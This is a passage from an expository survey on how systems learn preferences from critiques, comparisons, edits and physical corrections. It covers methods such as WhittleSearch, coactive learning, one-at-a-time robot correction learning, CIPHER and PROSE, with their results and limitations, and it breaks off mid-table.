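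A program that adds each critique to a list of preferences avoids the loop. It moves from the room to the cheaper apartment. When she mentions the ten minutes, it searches for a place that is cheap, unfurnished and close, and finds the studio.

Critiques can conflict once a program remembers them. No place on the list is at once the cheapest, unfurnished and close to the university, so treating all three wishes as hard constraints would rule out every place. Viappiani and colleagues use *soft constraints*, which give an item a penalty based on how badly it violates each wish. If someone wants at least 30 square metres, the penalty might be 0 for a flat that size or larger, 1 for a flat below 25, and 0.2 × (30 − size) in between, so a flat of 28 square metres gets 0.4. The program adds up the penalties and ranks the flats with the lowest totals first. It uses standard penalties, which won't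 suit everybody, so it shows several of the best flats and lets the person choose.

### Suggestions that bring out unstated wishes

People may never critique a feature that hardly varies among the examples. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only machines that weigh about three kilograms, and never think of asking for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions to the best matches. A good suggestion is not the best option under the preferences stated so far, but is likely to become the best if the person states one more. (In some cases, the person may form that preference only on seeing the suggestion.)

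When the student has mentioned only the rent, for example, the program assumes a 50% chance that she cares about each of the other three features. If she does, the chance that her preference would favour the studio over the cheaper rooms is 0.5 for the type of accommodation, 0.2 for the distance and 0.5 for the furniture. The chance that at least one preference will favour the studio is then

1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.25) = 0.49

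This is the highest figure for any of the seven places, so the program suggests the studio.

In a study with 40 students, one version of a housing search tool showed six matches and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. After using both versions, the students went through the whole list to find the place they liked best. Those who began without suggestions had found it 45% of the time at first and 80% after switching to the version with suggestions. Those who began with suggestions had found it 72% of the time at first and 67% after switching, so repeating the search doesn't seem to explain the first group's improvement. Comparing the first attempts, 45% against 72%, is fairest, but with only about 20 students in each group, the difference could still be due to chance.

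Fixed menus of features limit what people can critique. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (Antognini, 2022) presents recommenders that explain each suggestion with key phrases, which the user can critique over several rounds.

### From "shinier" to free phrases

Image databases rarely list qualities such as how shiny a shoe is. *WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2015) describes an image search that learns to measure them. Online workers compared pairs of images and judged, for instance, which shoe was more feminine. For each quality, the program found a weighted sum of colour and texture measurements that ordered the pairs as the workers had.

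A person searching for shoes can ask for one that is shinier than, less shiny than or as shiny as a shoe on the screen. For every image in the database, the program estimates the probability that the image fits each statement, then multiplies these probabilities to get a score. The estimates use an S-shaped curve like the one in the Bradley-Terry model. If a shoe has a 0.9 chance of being shinier than one example and a 0.8 chance of being less formal than another, its score is 0.72. Every earlier statement stays in the product, so the search has a memory of past feedback, which Entree lacked.

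The choice of example can also be informative. Suppose someone asks for a shoe less shiny than X when an even duller shoe, Y, is also on the screen. Kovashka and colleagues point out that the shoe the person wants is probably not duller than Y, because otherwise the person would have compared it with Y instead. The basic version of WhittleSearch uses only the literal comparison.

The researchers compared these statements with feedback that only marks images as similar or dissimilar to the target. In simulated searches, the target image generally rose through the ranking faster with the comparative statements. The advantage was clear for shoes and outdoor scenes but slight for faces, where marking another photograph of the same person as similar already helps a lot.

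People don't always choose useful comparisons. In one search, a user said that the shoe they wanted was less long on the leg than a boot, which is true of most shoes. A second version of WhittleSearch asks the questions itself, such as "Is your target more or less pointy than this one?" For each quality, it picks an image near the middle of the remaining range, then asks about the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. These questions help most in the first few rounds. Kovashka and colleagues expect people with only a vague idea of what they want to do better by browsing and choosing their own comparisons.

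WhittleSearch accepted feedback on only ten qualities of shoes, so people couldn't ask for details such as leopard print on the straps. *Dialog-based Interactive Image Retrieval* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2018) let people use any words they liked. In each round, a neural network combines the image it has just shown with the person's reply, adds this to a running summary of the conversation, and looks for the image closest to the summary. To train the network, the researchers collected 10,751 descriptions of how one shoe differs from another and used them to build a simulated user for many practice conversations. The network's reward depended on how high it ranked the target shoe.

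The researchers then had people hold 50 five-turn dialogues with their system and 50 with WhittleSearch. With free phrases, the right shoe ended up at the 89.9th percentile of the ranking on average, compared with the 70.3rd for WhittleSearch. In a test set of 4,658 shoes, that means about 470 shoes ranked ahead of the right one with free phrases and about 1,380 with WhittleSearch. Users also found free phrases more natural than choosing from a list.

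The two systems differed in how they analysed images and in the feedback they accepted, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole gap. For a better comparison, Guo and colleagues used simulated users and trained a version of their own system on phrases such as "more shiny", made from the ten qualities. Free phrases still worked better, even when the other version could use all ten qualities at once. But the simulation overstated how well the system worked. It reached the 98th percentile after two turns with simulated users, but did not reach it in five with real people.

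### Turning a phrase into a comparison

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) applies comparative remarks to robot arms. A *trajectory* is one complete movement of the arm and corresponds to a draft. The method represents trajectories and remarks as lists of numbers in a *shared latent space*, where a trajectory is a point and a remark is an arrow.

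To learn the map, the method needs pairs of trajectories and a phrase that describes the difference, such as "move faster". The phrase doesn't have to express what anybody wants. Write φ(A) and φ(B) for the positions of the two trajectories and ψ for the arrow of the phrase that describes the change from A to B. Training minimises

−log sigmoid(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

where the sigmoid is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result is small when the arrow points from A towards B. On new pairs in two simulated settings, the arrow pointed in broadly the right direction 84.9% and 82.9% of the time.

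When someone watches a trajectory and says "move farther from the stove", the method adds the phrase's arrow to the trajectory's position:

φ(improved) = φ(shown) + ψ

The improved trajectory is imaginary, but the method can treat the remark as a choice of that trajectory over the one the person saw, and learn from the choice with the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the person prefers this improvement to others they could have requested but didn't, such as a faster movement. Learning from both kinds of comparison worked better than learning from either alone. The assumption about unrequested improvements resembles the rule about omissions in Sumers and colleagues' game with coloured shapes, and fails in the same way if people mention what is easiest to say.

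Training also pushes all the arrows towards the same length. This probably makes it hard to distinguish "a bit farther" from "much farther".

Yang and colleagues also tried using each remark only to pick the next trajectory, without learning the person's preferences. The robot's movements improved, but it could get stuck switching between good trajectories without reaching the best one, much as the student went back and forth between two apartments.

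Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each gave 20 rounds of feedback in words and another 20 by choosing between two trajectories. In a survey afterwards, the method using words scored 23.9% higher on average. Rounds using words took 11.3% less time, even though people had to type, because they watched one movement instead of two. Nine of the ten found words time-efficient, compared with one for choices. But eight found choices convenient, compared with six for words.

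The study is small, and the time saved depends on the kind of draft. Watching a second robot movement takes as long as watching the first, but a client can take in two posters almost at a glance.

### Inferring which quality the person is judging

If someone prefers a chatbot reply that is both shorter and more formal than another, either quality could be the reason. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) presents BASIS, a method for inferring the reason while the system is in use, without further training. It starts with a list of candidates, such as possible replies, and a list of criteria, such as formality or empathy.

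1. It gives every combination of a candidate and a criterion a starting probability, usually the same for all.
2. It asks for feedback on the candidate or pair of candidates that should reduce its uncertainty most. With the two replies above, a good next question would compare a short, informal reply with a long, formal one.
3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It uses the Bradley-Terry model for choices, a bell curve for scores and an S-shaped curve for pass-or-fail verdicts.
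4. After the last answer, it can pick the most probable candidate, or rank them all by a weighted sum of their scores on the criteria.

The ranking uses the formula

U(x) = Σ P(criterion) × score of x on that criterion

This has the same form as the client's utility function, but the weights are now the system's current beliefs about which criterion matters.

Liang and Kawaguchi tested BASIS on three tasks. In one, it had to identify a hidden concept among 50 after six questions. In another, it chose the best of eight replies to a request and was scored on how often its choice beat the initial reply. In the third, it chose worked examples to help a language model solve reasoning problems. The comparison method used a fixed mixture of the same criteria, tuned in advance.

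| Task | Fixed mixture | BASIS | Given the right criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a concept | 56.0% | 68.1% | 79.5% |
| Choosing a reply | 61.4% | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Solving reasoning problems | 72.3% | 73.1% | 75.0% |

The gain is large only for the hidden concepts, where the researchers generated the feedback from one of the listed criteria. For replies, the gain is 2.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 3.5). For reasoning problems, the interval is −0.9 to 2.5, so there may be no gain.

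BASIS can't add a criterion that is missing from its list. When the researchers removed the most useful one, its score for choosing replies fell to 61.0%, slightly below the fixed mixture. A check on how well the remaining criteria explained the feedback flagged 72% of these cases, but also 9% of cases where the list was complete. Returning to the fixed mixture after a flag raised the score to 61.9%. Most of the feedback in these tests came from programs or existing ratings, and nobody has yet tried the method with people reacting live.

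### Combining words and choices

A comparative remark can name several features at once. In Guo and colleagues' study, a typical remark was about as long as three of the fixed phrases. If every choice halved the possibilities, finding one of WhittleSearch's 14,658 shoes would take 14 choices, and real choices usually reveal less because people make mistakes.

A client who asks for a "warmer" poster may want redder colours or a friendlier photograph of the band, and a system that always assumes the first will misread clients who mean the second. A choice between two finished posters doesn't depend on how the client uses words, but the posters may differ in more ways than the designer intended.

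It therefore makes sense to use words first and choices afterwards. After hearing "warmer", the designer can make one version with redder colours and another with a friendlier photograph, leaving everything else the same. If both meanings seemed equally likely, and clients pick the version they meant nine times out of ten, a single choice raises the probability of the chosen meaning from 0.5 to 0.9. Without the remark, the designer would have no reason to test those two features rather than the dozens of others on the poster. If the client dislikes both versions, they probably meant something else by "warmer".

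## Which part of a correction was intended

A client who is tired of describing the problem may open the file and change the poster themselves. Their edit can show the designer a version that neither a description nor a choice between two drafts would have suggested. But most edits change several things at once, and the client may have meant only one of them. If the client enlarges the band's name and the dates shrink to make room, the designer has to decide whether the client also wanted smaller dates.

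### Learning from small improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe a way to learn from edits that are better than the draft but not perfect. In each round, the system presents the draft x that scores highest under its current estimate of the person's weights. The person returns a somewhat better version, x′. If w stands for the person's true weights and ŵ for the system's estimate, the system then makes the update

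ŵ ← ŵ + φ(x′) − φ(x)

Each feature's weight rises if the correction increased that feature and falls if the correction decreased it. The estimate starts at zero, and the person never has to give a score.

The improvement can also come from ordinary behaviour. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and someone clicks B and D, the system can treat B, D, A, C as the improved list. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this on records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions using Google. According to rankings by human assessors, the new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining lists hadn't changed, because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The new lists were also accurate for students who saw Google's top ten results in reverse order.

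The method's performance is measured by *regret*, the amount by which a draft falls short of the best possible draft, x*. Over T rounds, the average regret is

(1/T) Σ [U(x*ₜ) − U(xₜ)]

How fast it falls depends on how much the person improves each draft. Feedback is *α-informative* if the edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best possible one:

U(x′ₜ) − U(xₜ) ≥ α [U(x*ₜ) − U(xₜ)] − ξₜ

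An α of 1 means the person always returns the best version, and an α of 0.1 means they close at least a tenth of the gap. The term ξₜ is an allowance for rounds in which they do less than this or make the draft worse. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that

average regret ≤ 2R‖w‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξₜ

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of true weights, and R is the greatest possible length of φ(x). If the person makes no mistakes, the second term is zero, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on regret. Someone who closes a quarter of the gap needs 16 times as many rounds to guarantee the same bound as someone who closes all of it.

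The proof compares two ways of measuring how far the estimate has moved:

1. The system chose x because it scored highest under ŵ, so x′ can't score higher under ŵ. The update therefore never points in the direction that ŵ already points. Each update has a length of at most 2R, so the squared length of ŵ grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds, ‖ŵ‖ is at most 2R√T.
2. Under the true weights, each update is worth exactly as much as the person's improvement, U(x′) − U(x). The product w · ŵ is therefore the sum of all the improvements so far.
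3. The product of two arrows is never greater than the product of their lengths, so the improvements add up to at most 2R‖w‖√T.
4. Each improvement is at least α times the gap, minus ξₜ. Dividing by αT gives the limit on average regret.

If someone kept finding large improvements, the total would grow in proportion to T. But it can only grow in proportion to √T, so the drafts must get better on average.

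No method can guarantee a faster rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims show this with a series of tasks that each depend on a feature irrelevant to the others, so earlier edits don't help with later tasks.

### What the guarantee asks of people

The guarantee doesn't require people to know the best draft or explain their changes, but it does make some demands:

- Whenever a better draft exists, the person has to find an improvement, and it can't be vanishingly small compared with the gap.
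- They have to judge every draft by the same weights, from the first round to the last.
- Everything they care about has to be on the system's list of features, and a weighted sum has to describe their taste.
- Their mistakes have to become rare or small. If the average ξ stays at 0.1 and α is 0.5, the limit never falls below 0.2.

In web-search simulations, cutting α from 1 to 0.1 raised regret by much less than a factor of ten. A simulated user who had to close at least a tenth of the gap often closed more. When no weighted sum fitted the feedback exactly, regret levelled off above zero, as expected from the formula.

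In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied a similar difference between editors of text. A simulated user edited summaries and emails written by a small language model so that they matched hidden preferences, such as "second person narrative". A *strong* editor applied every preference relevant to a text, while a *weak* one applied only a random selection each time. The researchers trained the model on these edits, then measured how much a strong editor still had to change. A score of 0.5 on this measure means about 50 word changes for every 100 words of the draft.

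| Training method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitating a weak editor hardly helped, because the edited texts were still far from what the editor wanted. Treating an edit as a preference assumes only that the new text is better than the old one. For emails, this worked equally well with weak and strong editors, but with strong edits to summaries it did worse than no training. Combining the two methods gave by far the best summaries but didn't help with emails edited by a weak editor.

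Because of this inconsistency, Misra and colleagues kept several trained models and chose between them during use based on the amount of editing. This approach wasn't the best in any of the four columns, but it was always close to the best.

### An editor who cuts jargon

An edit can be a real improvement and still teach the system the wrong lesson. Suppose an editor cares about two features of an article: jargon, counted in unexplained terms per hundred words, and length, in hundreds of words. The editor's true weights are −3 for jargon and +1 for length, so they dislike jargon but want plenty of detail. (These numbers are invented.)

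The system's first draft has a jargon score of 3 and a length of 5. The editor deletes the most technical passages, which cuts jargon to 1 but also cuts length to 2. The article's true utility rises from −4 to −1. An equally plain article of the original length would have scored 2, so the edit closes half the gap and α is 0.5.

The differences between the versions are −2 for jargon and −3 for length, and these become the system's new weights. It has learned "shorter" even more strongly than "plainer". Suppose it now has two options for the next article:

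| Next draft | Jargon | Length | Score under the learned weights | Score under the editor's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and fairly technical | 2 | 1 | −7 | −5 |
| Long and plain | 1 | 5 | −17 | 2 |

The system picks the short article, which is a hundred words long and contains more jargon than the version the editor sent back. If the editor turns it into the long, plain one, the differences are −1 and +4, and the learned weights become −3 and +1. These equal the editor's own weights only because the numbers are convenient.

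The guarantee allows for this kind of mistake because it limits the average regret over many rounds, not the regret of the next draft. But the editor has had to repair damage that their own correction caused. With dozens of features, they would have many more side effects to undo.

### Pushing a robot arm

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem with people who push a robot arm off its planned path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an arm that carries a cup of coffee too high above a table. Someone who pushes the arm down may also tilt the cup by accident.

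Many robots give way when pushed, then return to their original path. Losey and colleagues' robot treats the push as evidence about what the person wants. It spreads the push smoothly along the planned path to estimate the path the person had in mind, then compares the features of the two paths. It uses the difference to change the weights it gives those features, and plans a new path for the rest of the task. If someone pushes the robot away from one obstacle, it will also keep farther away from the next.

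The simplest version, *all-at-once* learning, changes the weight of every feature that differs between the paths. Losey and colleagues derived this method from Bayes' rule with several simplifications, and found that it matches the coactive learning update except for a constant that sets the step size.

In the first study, ten people corrected a robot arm on three tasks, such as keeping a cup upright. When the robot learned from their corrections, people pushed less, spent less time correcting it and got movements closer to the target. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for a robot that returned to its old path, but they didn't find it any more predictable.

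Each of these tasks had only one feature to correct. To deal with side effects, Losey and colleagues developed *one-at-a-time* learning, which assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot picks the feature that changed the most and ignores the others, though the person can correct a different feature a moment later. Ideally, the robot would calculate how its best path would change if each weight changed, and pick the feature whose predicted change best matched the push, but that takes too long while the arm is moving.

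Applying this shortcut directly to the edited article would make matters worse. Length changed by 3 and jargon by 2, so the system would learn only "shorter". Losey and colleagues instead put all features on a common scale. If jargon usually ranges from 0 to 4 and length from 0 to 10, jargon changed by 0.5 of its range and length by 0.3, so the system correctly picks jargon. But if articles are never longer than 500 words, length changed by 0.6 of its range, and the system picks length again.

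The slower calculation might do better. If the system's model included the fact that removing jargon usually shortens an article, it could treat a drop in both jargon and length as the expected result of a correction aimed at jargon.

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules using simulated people. When the corrections were perfect, the rules worked equally well. When the simulated people tended to pull the cup towards their body by accident, they had to correct the all-at-once robot at an average of 5.24 points in the movement, and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56.

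Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. In one task, only the cup's height above the table was wrong, and in the other, its angle was wrong too.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No clear difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final height of the cup | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final angle of the cup | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
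| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

The final height and angle here come from the path the robot would have planned with the weights it had learned by the end. The poor result for height when only height was wrong shows the drawback of the rule: whenever it selects the wrong feature, it discards the push's information about the right one.

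People felt that the one-at-a-time robot was better at learning what they meant and that they had to undo less. But they spent about as much time and force on corrections with either rule, and felt about equally successful. They also knew which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their ratings. With only two features to correct, the study can't show how well the rule would work for an article or a poster with dozens of them.

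### Reading corrections together

Sometimes a side effect of one correction can be understood only after seeing the next correction. Suppose the editor first deletes the technical passages, then replaces them with plain explanations. The first pass lowers the article's jargon score from 3 to 1 and its length score from 5 to 2. The second brings the length score back to 5. Together, the edits make the article plainer without changing its length.

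A system that learns after the first pass may produce a new, shorter draft before the editor has added the explanations, so it helps to wait until the editor has finished. But waiting isn't always possible with a moving robot, and comparing only the first and last versions can leave out useful evidence, as it did when Li and colleagues had people redirect two robot arms carrying groceries.

Their method gives each possible goal a score that weighs how well the paths serve it against the effort of the pushes:

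D = Σ δᴷ⁻ᵗ U(x′ₜ) − γ Σ (effort of correction t)²

K is the number of corrections so far, and x′ₜ is the path after correction t. The number δ determines how heavily earlier paths count compared with the latest one, and γ determines how heavily effort counts against a goal.

A raw score would favour goals that almost any path satisfies. The method therefore compares each score with the highest score someone with that goal could have reached in the same number of corrections. Finding that maximum requires searching over when and how hard to push, so the computer does it before the task starts.

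Li and colleagues also had 15 people use a web browser to steer simulated robots past a danger zone. The final movement was a much less reliable guide to what people wanted when two robots had to stay in formation than when there was only one robot. People could correct only one robot at a time, so even their best efforts left parts of the route out of formation.

For the article, a series would correspond to all the changes in one editing session. But the formula provides no way to identify where one series ends and the next begins, and an editor may return the next day with a different purpose.

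### Asking for a reason

None of these methods can learn about a feature that isn't on its list. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) describes a system that can add features. It learns from improved versions, as in coactive learning, but after each one it checks whether any set of weights could explain all the improvements so far. If not, it asks the person why the latest version is better and turns the answer into a new feature.

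Suppose the editor lowers the jargon in one article from 3 to 1, then raises it in another from 1 to 3, without changing the length of either. No single weight for jargon can make both edits improvements. When the system asks about the second article, the editor explains that it is for engineers. The system then adds a feature for jargon in articles for engineers. A weight of −1 for jargon in general and +2 for the new feature would make both edits improvements. In Teso and colleagues' example, a traveller explains a change to a trip by saying "I prefer indoor activities during winter", which also combines two facts into one feature.

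The guarantee needs one more term:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ (ξₜ + ηₜ)

ηₜ is the part of each improvement that comes from features the system doesn't yet have. If such features keep contributing, the limit stays above zero however many rounds there are. A good answer removes the largest contribution.

Teso and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with 20 simulated users each. The users made the smallest change that improved a suggestion and usually gave an important reason when asked.

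In the first task, the system had to find a user's favourite point on a grid covered by 50 rectangles. Each user preferred points inside some of the rectangles and outside the others. Coactive critiquing started with two of the rectangles and added others by querying the user.

| Features available | Rounds until the typical user got the best point |
|---|---|
| All 50 from the start | 11 |
| Two at first, rising to about 30 | 41 |
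| A fixed random selection of 40 | Never |

Coactive critiquing overtook the version with 40 fixed features after 18 rounds, when it had acquired only 14, because having the right features mattered more than having many. Asking only when the improvements conflicted worked nearly as well as asking every time, and took fewer questions.

The second task was to plan trips between ten cities in Trentino, Italy. From about the 50th round, coactive critiquing did about as well as a version that had started with 60% of the possible features. It had acquired about 20 features by then, while the other version had about 75.

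These results probably overstate how useful people's answers would be. The simulated users knew the true weights and could always name something that had contributed to the improvement. The students in Wilson and colleagues' poster experiment, who seem to have been misled by their own reasons, suggest that real people may not manage this. Teso and colleagues also assume that an interface turns each answer into a measurable feature. (Language models can now summarise a history of edits in words, which may make this step easier.)

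The test for asking can also produce too many questions or too few. A careless person may contradict themselves, which could make the system ask a question every round, although this didn't happen in the experiments. The editor's first cut to the article wouldn't have prompted a question, because the weights −2 and −3 explain it perfectly well. The system would have continued to infer that the editor wanted shorter articles. A question at that point could have prevented the bad draft that followed.

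### When people step in

The timing of a correction is also evidence about what the person wants. If someone grabs a robot arm as soon as it turns away from the red hole and towards the blue one, the red hole is a likely goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, applied this idea to 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm putting blocks into coloured holes. Some of the arm's planned movements were slightly off target or headed for the wrong hole.

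The researchers first trained a model to predict when people would step in, based on features such as how directly the arm was moving towards the goal. The model could then estimate, for any possible goal, how likely a person was to intervene at the moment they did. The researchers used Bayes' rule to give more probability to goals that made an intervention at that moment more likely.

Wang and colleagues combined this estimate with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections that began in the first 90% of the planned movement, the combination identified the goal more accurately than either source alone. When they included later corrections, position and direction worked better without timing. Timing also added nothing once people had let go of the arm, because they usually did so very close to the goal. Timing is therefore most useful for responding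 before the correction is complete.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn 876 of these corrections into series of comparisons. They rank the corrected movement above the one it replaced, which uses how the person intervened. To use when the person intervened, they also rank each moment before the intervention above the next, assuming that the person was growing less satisfied.

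Comparing how people intervened worked particularly well for inferring the goal, and comparing when they intervened worked particularly well for predicting how soon the next correction would come. In the tests used to choose the settings, the average error in predicting that time was 0.94 seconds when comparing when people intervened and 1.18 seconds when comparing how. Using both kinds of comparison gave good results on both tasks, including for people whose corrections the model had never seen, but it wasn't significantly better than the best single kind on either task.

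The same tests suggest that a weighted sum of features may not describe what people want well. When the goal was inferred from comparisons of how people intervened, the weighted sum had an error of 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.07 for a small neural network using the same features.

A writing program could record where an editor stops reading and starts typing, but the evidence so far comes from robot arms. The timing would be much harder to interpret if the editor read the whole article before changing anything.

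### Changing the surroundings instead

Another way to avoid side effects is to keep the draft fixed and change something else. Suppose a robot arm passes over a laptop with a cup beside it. Pushing the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup, so the robot can't tell which object the person was worried about. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person moves the laptop instead, and the robot repeats the same movement. If the movement becomes acceptable, the laptop's new position must be the reason.

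Their method, FERRET, learns a new feature from a series of positions that run from bad to good. It can use positions of the arm, of an object, or both. The researchers compared three versions of FERRET with an older method it builds on. When the laptop and the cup were side by side, none of the methods could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered. When the laptop moved instead, the version of FERRET that measured each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right area to avoid. The other two versions learned to avoid too wide an area, and the older method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

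The two versions that had done worse were better at learning a preference that depended on what the robot was carrying. In that test, the robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. The examples showed the arm moving with each kind of cup, and marked the movements with a closed cup as equally acceptable.

An editor could do something similar by leaving an article unchanged and naming a reader it would suit. "This would be fine for engineers" suggests that the problem is jargon rather than length, because the article is still the same length. This is less conclusive than moving a laptop, since engineers may also want more detail or a different tone. It is also unclear whether people would choose to correct a robot's surroundings, because Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

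## Turning a history of edits into a description of preferences

When the editor cut the jargon from an article, a system that tracked only jargon and length learned a stronger preference for shorter text than for plainer text. A language model that saw both versions could have written "explain technical terms in plain words". Such a statement is a *preference description*. A system can add it to the prompt for the next article, and the editor can read and correct it.

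A written description of the lesson may still not match what the editor meant. The same edit also fits "keep articles short", so the language model's choice between descriptions is a guess.

### One phrase for each edit

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced this approach. In their framework, PRELUDE, a user repeatedly asks for a text, receives a draft and edits it before using it. The system tries to keep the total amount of editing low:

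total cost = Σ d(xₜ, x′ₜ)

Here xₜ is the draft in round t and x′ₜ is the edited version. The *edit distance* d is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It is a rough measure of effort. Deleting a paragraph of 50 tokens adds 50 to d, even if it takes one keystroke, and moving the paragraph can add 100, because each token is deleted once and inserted once.

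Their algorithm, CIPHER, goes through the same steps in every round:

1. It finds the past tasks whose source material is most similar to the new one.
2. A language model condenses the descriptions stored with those tasks into one.
3. The language model writes a draft, with the description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the user changed a lot, the language model compares the two versions and suggests a phrase that explains the changes. CIPHER stores the phrase with the task. If the user changed almost nothing, it stores the description it has just used.

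The last step treats light edits separately because a language model that has to explain an almost untouched draft will conclude that the user has no preferences, when in fact the draft already met them.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as a simulated user. The user's hidden preferences depended on the source of the material. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to use bullet points, while summaries of news stories had to suit young children. CIPHER received the material but not the name of its source. The simulated user first decided whether a draft was good enough and edited it only if it wasn't, because GPT-4 otherwise rewrote even satisfactory drafts.

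| Method | Total edit distance, summaries | Total edit distance, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all tasks | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past drafts and edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Using one description for everything made the summaries worse than learning nothing, probably because a style that suits a children's story is wrong for a set of notes. CIPHER reduced the editing of summaries by nearly a third, to about 165 tokens per summary, compared with 33 when the system knew the true preferences. On emails, a version of CIPHER with a different measure of similarity reduced editing even more, to a total of 8,391 tokens, 73% less than without learning.

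Gao and colleagues found that most failures on summaries came from the step that explains an edit. CIPHER often missed that the user wanted short sentences or a story told in the second person. Combining the descriptions lost more detail. If some stored phrases included "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the combined description often left out the second person. The prompts may have contributed, because they limited the output to a "short phrase" and to preferences that are "widely used".

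Seven people also compared CIPHER's summaries with those of the method that puts past edits in the prompt, and a majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs. But the researchers told them which style to prefer, so the test shows that the summaries fitted a stated preference, not that CIPHER could infer a person's own taste.

### Testing a description by writing from it

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues criticise PRELUDE as a test. Its simulated user either accepts or rejects a draft, so a draft that meets 65% of the preferences may be accepted as easily as one that meets them all, and the system then has nothing more to learn from. Edit distance also varied widely between drafts that a model wrote from the same description.

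Some of the hidden preferences overlapped, and others, such as "clear", described what language models do anyway. In the email results, only 27% of the past cases retrieved by the best version of CIPHER came from the right kind of source, when picking at random among the four kinds would give 25%. The overlap may explain how it saved so much editing, since it can hardly have done so by finding the right cases.

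The researchers' own method, PROSE, learns from texts the user has written without seeing a draft, rather than from edits. Suppose the user has summarised a paper as a tweet full of emojis and alliteration, and the current description says only "write briefly". PROSE writes its own summary from that description, compares it with the user's, and adds a missing preference, perhaps for emojis. It repeats this with the new description, up to five times. CIPHER never checks in this way whether its explanation would reproduce what the user did.

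PROSE then splits the description into separate preferences, has a language model score how well the user's other texts support each one, and removes those with low scores. For instance, the preference "include personal details about characters" may fit one story and nothing else the user has written.

To test PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a new benchmark called PLUME, in which GPT-4o plays users with clearly different preferences, such as "write in the style of old-timey radio". GPT-4o also scores how well each text matches the preferences, from −2 to 2. These are the averages for four language models on summaries and emails:

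| What the writing model received | Match with the true preferences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
| A description made in one step with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's past texts | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and the past texts | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

The paper reports a 33% improvement over CIPHER, measured as a share of the distance between the top and bottom rows of the table. About 21 of those 33 points came from better prompts, since the one-step version works much like CIPHER. The other 12 came from repeatedly rewriting the description and checking it, and the check alone added less than two.

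PROSE's descriptions were also much longer than CIPHER's, averaging about 630 characters across the four models, compared with about 86. On average, though, they were only slightly more similar to the true preferences, scoring 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 1.44 for CIPHER's. The gap was larger when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, at about 1.9 against 1.5. A description can apparently improve the drafts without identifying the preference. When users wanted the style of a tweet, for example, the language models tended to list features such as emojis and a hashtag or two, rather than name the style.

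The user's past texts were a better guide than any inferred description. They were especially useful for structure, while PROSE did better on tone, such as being "sharply critical". With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, however, PROSE was slightly ahead overall (1.35 against 1.32). Its descriptions took up about a tenth as much space in the prompt. Sixteen people compared the results and preferred writing based on both past texts and descriptions to writing based on past texts alone 69% of the time.

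### Three ways to train on an edit

A system can also learn from edits without describing them, by *fine-tuning*, which means training the language model further on a person's edits. Misra and colleagues, whose experiments with strong and weak editors found no method that was always best, also analysed why. Suppose a user changes "Kindly utilise the attached form" to "Please use the attached form". Training can treat this edit in three ways:

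| The edit as | What the model learns | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| A target | To write texts like the edited one | −log p(x′) |
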